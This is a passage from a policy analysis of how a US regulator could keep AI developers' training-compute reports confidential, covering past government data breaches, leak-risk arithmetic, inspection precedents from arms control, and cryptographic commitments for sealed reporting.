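The chipmakers may not have trusted BIS to keep the data secret, and they may also have worried about how the government would use it. The administration wanted Congress to subsidize chip manufacturing in the United States, with Intel as a likely beneficiary, and it was restricting sales to some Chinese companies that bought from Asian chipmakers. An official could have used a customer list for either purpose without leaking it. Even if the chipmakers trusted BIS, their contracts required them to keep customers' information secret.

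Requiring answers might have solved part of this problem for companies that mainly feared leaks. The government threatened to use its powers under the Act, but the answers were voluntary, so section 705(d) did not protect them. If BIS had used those powers, that section would have applied, and the chipmakers could have told their customers that the law left them no choice.

The request to chipmakers resembles AI reporting more closely than the European studies do. It came from the same agency, involved a few very large companies and relied on the same statute. But it is only one case, and the Asian chipmakers, unlike American AI developers, had governments that could complain to Washington on their behalf. They were also protecting their customers' secrets more than their own, which makes them most similar to the cloud companies that rent machines to AI developers. If BIS asked a cloud company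 which developers were renting its largest clusters, the company would have the same reason as TSMC to leave out the names.

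## Leaks of company data held by governments, and safeguards against them

The chipmakers that withheld their customers' names from BIS in 2021 had some reason to doubt that a government could keep the names confidential. In 2011, a US senator published the positions of more than 200 oil traders, which a regulator had collected in confidence. Hackers have also broken into several government systems that hold company data.

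| Case | Data exposed | Route | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil traders' positions, 2011 | Names and holdings from 2007–2008 | A regulator's files reached a senator's office | Critics of oil speculation |
| SEC filing system, 2016 | Unpublished company earnings | Hackers got past the login controls | Stock traders |
| Commerce Department email, 2023 | Mailboxes of the Secretary and of BIS staff | Hackers forged logins with a stolen Microsoft key | Probably the Chinese government |
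| Chemical-security tool, 2024 | Possibly security plans and staff records | Hackers used a flaw in remote-access software | Unknown |
| Canadian export permits, 2026 | About 125,000 documents | Hackers, apparently with AI tools | Unknown |

There is no public evidence that a commercial competitor used the data in any of these cases.

### A senator, a newspaper and 200 oil traders

In 2008, when oil reached $147 a barrel, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) demanded confidential data on oil positions from dealers. Lynch (2011), in *U.S. oil speculative data released by Senator, sparking ire*, reported that a House committee formally requested the data and the law required the CFTC to comply. The data then somehow reached the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, where an adviser passed it to a Wall Street Journal reporter. The CFTC learned of the leak when someone from the same office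 emailed the agency the data and asked to discuss it.

In August 2011 Sanders posted the traders' names and positions online, as McCallion describes in *Commodity trading data leak relights speculation debate*. He argued in his office's *CFTC Report Reveals Rampant Speculation in Oil Markets* that Americans had a right to know who had caused the price rise. A legislator who believed AI companies were hiding something dangerous could make the same case for publishing their training reports.

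The head of the Futures Industry Association warned that traders would avoid American markets if their positions might be exposed to the public "and their competitors". The warning is unusually direct about the fear of rivals, but it came from a lobbyist while regulators were preparing limits on traders' positions. The leaked data were also three years old, so a rival could hardly have traded on them.

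### Theft for profit and theft for intelligence

The theft from EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, is the only one of these cases with a known cash value. Companies can send EDGAR a test file before an official filing, and some include their real quarterly earnings. According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker copied these files and passed them to traders, who bought or sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per announcement.

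These traders made money from the companies' secrets without competing with the companies. Someone who stole an AI developer's training plans could likewise profit by trading shares in the developer or its chip supplier. The SEC detected the break-in during 2016 but didn't discover the possible trading until August 2017, according to the ABA Journal.

The 2023 intrusion into Commerce Department email is a closer parallel to AI reporting. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had forged logins with a Microsoft key from 2016. They read the email of more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, at 22 organizations, and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department noticed first, because it had paid extra for a detailed access log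 and written its own alert based on that log.

The hackers read BIS mailboxes, among others, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025). Just over a year after the intrusion, BIS proposed that AI developers email their quarterly notices.

In January 2024 hackers got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Chemical plants had used it to report their holdings of dangerous chemicals, their weaknesses and their security plans. It also held personal data on 506,191 people. According to CISA's account, attached to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley (Grassley, 2025), the hackers apparently had access for two days. CISA found no sign that they had copied anything, but the system was so old and recorded so little that CISA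 "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence".

That program's legal authority had lapsed in July 2023, six months before the break-in, but CISA still held the files. AI developers have a similar reason to ask what BIS would do with old training reports if the Defense Production Act expired.

### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

The hack of Canada's online export-permit system is the closest recent parallel, because BIS also handles export licenses. Canada's foreign ministry learned of the breach on November 25, 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). The hackers appear to have used AI tools. They compromised about 125,000 documents and affected some 4,600 people and organizations, as Caruso-Moro and Niari (2026) report in *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*.

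Hackers breached a Canadian government system that handles permits for military goods and technology (Washenko, 2026, *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*). Permit applications typically name the product, the buyer and the intended use, so a competitor could learn from them what a company sells and to whom. The government has not said publicly who was responsible, and it may take months to learn whether anyone used the files.

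In 2026, hackers also breached two US government systems that hold information from companies. The Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions took systems offline in November, and had not disclosed what the hackers might have seen when the hack was reported (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). Earlier in the year, hackers entered a Homeland Security network that officials use to share sensitive information with companies and foreign partners (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*).

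Suppliers have often been a weak point in government data security. In December 2024 the Treasury learned that hackers backed by the Chinese state had entered its network with a key stolen from a software supplier, according to Axios' *Treasury Department responds to "major" breach linked to China* (2024). CNN later reported that the hackers had reached the office that reviews foreign takeovers, which works under another section of the Defense Production Act. In February 2025 two employees of Opexus, which makes record-keeping software for nearly every federal agency, compromised the company's systems. Both had previous convictions for hacking the State Department, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). Training reports could therefore leak through a company BIS had hired, even if BIS itself handled them carefully.

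### Has section 705 survey data ever leaked?

There is no publicly known leak of a company's answers to a section 705 survey. In a letter to survey recipients, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had completed more than 60 of these surveys since 1986.

BIS has a good record, but it might not have noticed a theft. In a test that the inspector general reported in June 2025, testers began with access to three BIS networks, as if they were disloyal employees or hackers who had already broken in. They extracted more than 100,000 fictitious records, including passport numbers. BIS had no tool to stop them and discovered the loss only four days later, when it reviewed the attack.

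On one network, BIS detected nothing, even when the testers tried to trigger alerts. That network had no detection software because BIS staff wrongly assumed that the department provided it. On the other two networks, BIS noticed the testers about nine days into the test, when they deliberately did something likely to trigger an alert.

The test makes the absence of known leaks much less reassuring, although it doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get in. The public also doesn't know what was in the BIS mailboxes that hackers read in 2023. BIS accepted all 13 of the inspector general's recommendations.

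### Why these cases can't give a leak rate

Even a perfect record would not settle the matter for a firm with a lot to lose. Suppose that the chance of a leak is p each year, that the years are independent, and that BIS would have noticed any leak. The probability of 40 years without one is

(1 − p)^40

If the annual risk of a leak were 7 percent, the chance of a clean record over 40 years would be about 5 percent. BIS's clean record since 1986 therefore makes an annual risk much above 7 percent unlikely, but it is consistent with any lower figure. In the earlier example, a firm that would lose $1 billion from a leak would report only if it put the annual risk below about 1 percent. To rule out a risk above 1 percent with the same confidence, BIS would need a clean record of about 300 years. If BIS noticed only half of all leaks, its 40-year record would rule out only risks above about 14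 percent.

Counting reports instead of years doesn't help estimate the risk of a leak, because a single break-in can expose all the files, as in Canada. A Bureau of Industry and Security notice estimates that the bureau's section 705 surveys have 28,000 respondents, and the *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* estimates that the bureau processed about 30,500 export license applications in 2025. The lack of a known leak among these tens of thousands of files doesn't show that the risk to each one is tiny.

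A better calculation would divide the number of breaches by the combined years of operation of all government systems that hold company secrets. There is no public count of those systems. The cases described here can't be used to estimate it, since they were included because something went wrong.

Past rates might also be a poor guide to the risk for AI reports. Spies would probably work harder to get the plans of a leading AI developer than to get an old survey of rocket-engine suppliers, and AI tools may make break-ins easier. Given what the inspector general found, the 1 percent annual chance of theft assumed in the earlier example was probably too low for the BIS networks of 2025, but nobody can say by how much.

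### Leaks from the firms themselves

Competitors have easier ways to learn a developer's secrets than breaking into a government computer. In January 2026, a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had taken secrets about its Grok model before a planned move to OpenAI. A departing employee can also simply remember a training method, leaving no evidence for a court to find.

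Data also leaks from AI firms' own computers and from their suppliers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and read discussions of the company's technology. In March 2026 Fortune found draft announcements of Anthropic's then-unreleased Mythos model in a data store that anyone could open. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that hackers had stolen the names and email addresses of some of its developer customers from Mixpanel, a company that analyzed its web traffic.

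Some of these cases allegedly involved a rival or would-be rival, unlike the government breaches. This suggests that departing staff are a greater danger than government breaches, although firms also have more reason to investigate and sue when an employee leaves for a competitor.

If a rival already has a 30 percent chance of learning a developer's plans from its staff in time to use them, a leaked report would cost the developer $700 million on average instead of $1 billion. The annual risk of a leak at which the developer would start hiding would rise from about 1 percent to 1.4 percent.

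A developer might still worry more about leaks from the report than from its employees. It needs employees to train a model, and it can choose and monitor them, but it has no say in whom BIS hires. A training report also gathers in a few pages information that an employee might know only part of. If BIS stored several developers' reports together, one theft could expose all of those developers' plans.

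### Matching safeguards to routes

Each safeguard blocks some routes and leaves others open. Most also make the reports less useful to the regulator or to the public.

| Route | Safeguard | Cost to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers read an official's email | Secure upload, then storage on an isolated computer | Fewer officials can use the report, and warnings travel more slowly |
| Someone steals or misdirects a report | Ranges or yes/no answers instead of exact figures | The regulator can't see trends or check the calculation |
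| Rivals learn of a run before release | Reporting after the run has finished | The regulator gets no advance warning |
| An official joins a competitor | A waiting period | The agency finds it harder to hire experts |
| A legislator publishes the report | A reading room where nobody can make copies | Legislators can't easily show voters the evidence |

The isolated storage that SIIA requested would have protected the reports from the hackers who read BIS email in 2023. BIS would also have to monitor the isolated computer, because the inspector general's test showed that a network can appear secure in its documentation but have no working system for detecting intruders.

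Ranges work well when the regulator only needs to know the rough scale of an activity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries declare each plant's output of certain common industrial chemicals only as a broad range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A developer could similarly report that a run will take between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. Reporting only whether a run exceeds 10^26 operations would reveal still less, but the regulator could not tell a run barely over the threshold from one ten times larger, and would have little evidence for deciding when to move the threshold.

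Delayed reporting has the biggest drawback, because advance warning was one of the main purposes of the BIS proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told BIS that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. It also wanted companies to tell BIS promptly, for example within a week, if they unexpectedly decided to start a large run. Otherwise a developer could begin a risky run just after filing a report. One compromise would be to require immediate notice that a large run is about to start but let the developer describe it later.

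A waiting period before officials can work for a developer would guard against leaks that criminal penalties miss, because enforcing it doesn't require proving what someone remembered. The main federal law on former officials, 18 U.S.C. 207, limits their lobbying of the government but does not generally stop an official who has read one developer's plans from going to work for another. A one-year wait would outlast the six months of plans covered by a quarterly notice.

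The government would probably have to pay people during the wait. If a year's pay cost $200,000 and the wait lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion leak by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million. Recruitment is the harder problem, because AI experts can earn far more elsewhere. The Commerce Department had already lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, according to a July 2026 letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Without experts, an agency might keep its reports secret but fail to understand them.

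### Three tiers of secrecy

An agency doesn't have to protect everything in a report equally. MIRI proposed three tiers:

| Tier | What it would contain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Secret training methods, the location of model weights, details of cybersecurity | Very few people, under the strictest protection |
| Middle | Results and methods of safety tests | Particular agencies and trusted partners |
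| Lowest | General information that would do little harm if released | A wider audience |

MIRI did not assign training compute or future plans to a tier. Plans are among the parts of a report most valuable to a rival, so they seem to belong in the highest tier until the model's release and in a lower one afterwards. An agency could apply this rule automatically by attaching an expiry date to each answer.

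MIRI also wanted BIS to ask about new training techniques and recent efficiency breakthroughs. This information would help BIS notice when a compute threshold had become outdated, but it could also make a leak many times more damaging to the firm. Strict handling in the highest tier might not offset the added harm.

Tiers can also hide too much, because officials may be blamed for a leak if they put a document in too low a tier but rarely face any consequence for putting it in too high a one. MIRI warned BIS that the sensitivity of the data should not become an excuse for insufficient reporting or oversight. It suggested sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests with the government's AI safety institute even if the public could not see them. The institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the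 US center for AI safety* (2026).

An agency could keep the public better informed by publishing facts about its own work, such as how many reports it received late and how often it asked a developer to change something. Competitors would learn very little from these facts. But there are so few developers that even a count could identify one of them, so the agency might have to delay publication by a year.

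### What weapons inspectors do about trade secrets

Arms-control negotiators have faced the same conflict between inspection and trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, and they have inspected industrial sites thousands of times since 1997. Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their production methods.

The treaty therefore has an annex on confidentiality. The inspecting organization may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Its employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The organization must give a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about sites there. A special commission can consider disputes over leaks, but the organization is not liable for leaks by its staff.

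When one country accuses another of cheating and demands an inspection, the treaty allows *managed access*. The inspected country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It can ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way.

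Inspectors of AI developers could use similar methods. They could pick machines at random and check how many operations each had performed, while the developer kept its code off the screen. The drawback is that a machine kept covered during the inspection might be the one breaking the rules. It is also hard to judge how well managed access would work in a serious dispute, because as of 2025 no country had demanded one of these challenge inspections.

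Negotiators failed to agree on similar inspections for biological weapons. The 1972 treaty banning those weapons has no inspection system, and from 1995 governments worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. American drug companies feared that they would lose trade secrets. An inspector who sampled a fermentation tank could leave with the microbe that made the product, and a rival could grow more of it.

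The United States rejected the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. It said the protocol would endanger confidential business information and the American biodefense program, and it doubted that the proposed site visits would catch cheaters. Industry's fears were therefore only one reason the protocol failed, and it is unclear whether better protection of trade secrets would have saved it. The American chemical industry had similar fears about the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it helped negotiators design the inspections and supported the treaty.

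AI training resembles both industries. A training method, like a microbe, can be easy to carry away and worth copying. But inspectors can measure the equipment and power used in a large training run, as they can at a chemical plant, without learning the method. Training compute is therefore a better subject for inspection than training methods.

### Sealing a record now and opening it later

Cryptography offers a way to get some of the benefit of an early report without handing over its contents. A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope that the firm can't alter and the regulator can't open. In its simplest form it has four steps:

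1. The firm writes a record m, such as the start date, cluster and planned compute of a run. It also generates a long random number r.
2. It calculates c = H(r, m), where H is a *hash function*, which turns any input into a short string of characters. It sends c to the regulator and keeps r and m.
3. The regulator stores c with the date. If hackers steal it, they learn nothing useful about the run.
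4. If the regulator later has reason to ask, the firm reveals r and m. The regulator calculates H(r, m) and checks that it matches c.

With a sound hash function, the firm can't find a different record that gives the same c, so it can't rewrite its plans afterwards. The random number r prevents a thief from guessing the record. Suppose the record held only a start date within the next year and a compute figure between 10^25 and 10^27, rounded to two significant figures. There would be about 66,000 possible records, and without r a thief could try them all in less than a second.

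The firm can also seal each field separately and later open only one. A regulator investigating a late notice could then see the start date without learning how much compute the run used.

Another kind of commitment allows arithmetic on sealed numbers. In a *Pedersen commitment*, the firm seals a number m as

c = g^m × h^r

where g and h are public constants and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. Suppose that a developer trains a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 operations. Counting in units of 10^24, it seals the numbers 60 and 70. The regulator multiplies the two commitments, and the developer opens only the product, revealing a total of 130, or 1.3 × 10^26. The regulator learns that the two stages together exceed the threshold of 10^26 but not how the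 developer divided the compute between them.

If even the total is too sensitive, the firm can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement about a sealed number without revealing the number. For example, the firm could prove that its total was below 10^26. An ordinary computer can produce this kind of proof for a single number in well under a second.

### Is the sealed record true?

A commitment stops a firm from changing its record, but the firm can still commit to a false record or leave out a run. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking the record against logs kept by the chips. Each chip would occasionally log a hash of the model weights held in its memory, and the firm could not alter the log. The firm would keep a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors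 would read the logs of some randomly chosen chips and ask the firm for the transcript that explained each hash. They could then repeat a small part of the training to check that it produced the weights the firm had recorded.

Inspectors would not need to check many chips. If a developer used 10 percent of its chips for an undeclared run, and each of those chips had logged it, a random sample of 30 of the developer's chips would include at least one that was used 96 percent of the time. But this works only if inspectors know about all the chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory to their owners.

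Repeating part of the training would expose the developer's methods to whoever did it, so Shavit suggested using a computing cluster that both sides trusted. Repeating it is also technically difficult, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. In 2024 Megha Srivastava and colleagues showed how to control these differences by recording how the original calculation rounded its numbers, and tested the method on small models.

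A zero-knowledge proof of the entire training run would expose nothing, but generating one is far too slow. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system took about 15 minutes to prove one step of training for a model with 10 million parameters. Leading models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters, and each of their training steps processes far more data.

By 2025 researchers were combining several weaker checks instead of relying on one proof. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They found that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. A regulator could start collecting simple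 commitments immediately, but it would need inspections or informants to check whether they were true.

Sealed records would also weaken oversight in ways that better technology can't fix. A regulator that sees only c can't notice an alarming plan and ask about it before the run begins. It can check only the facts it thought to have the firm record. A firm could claim to have lost r, so the law would have to treat a record the firm can't open as a failure to report. Legislators and journalists would see even less than the regulator and would have to trust it to know when to have a record opened.
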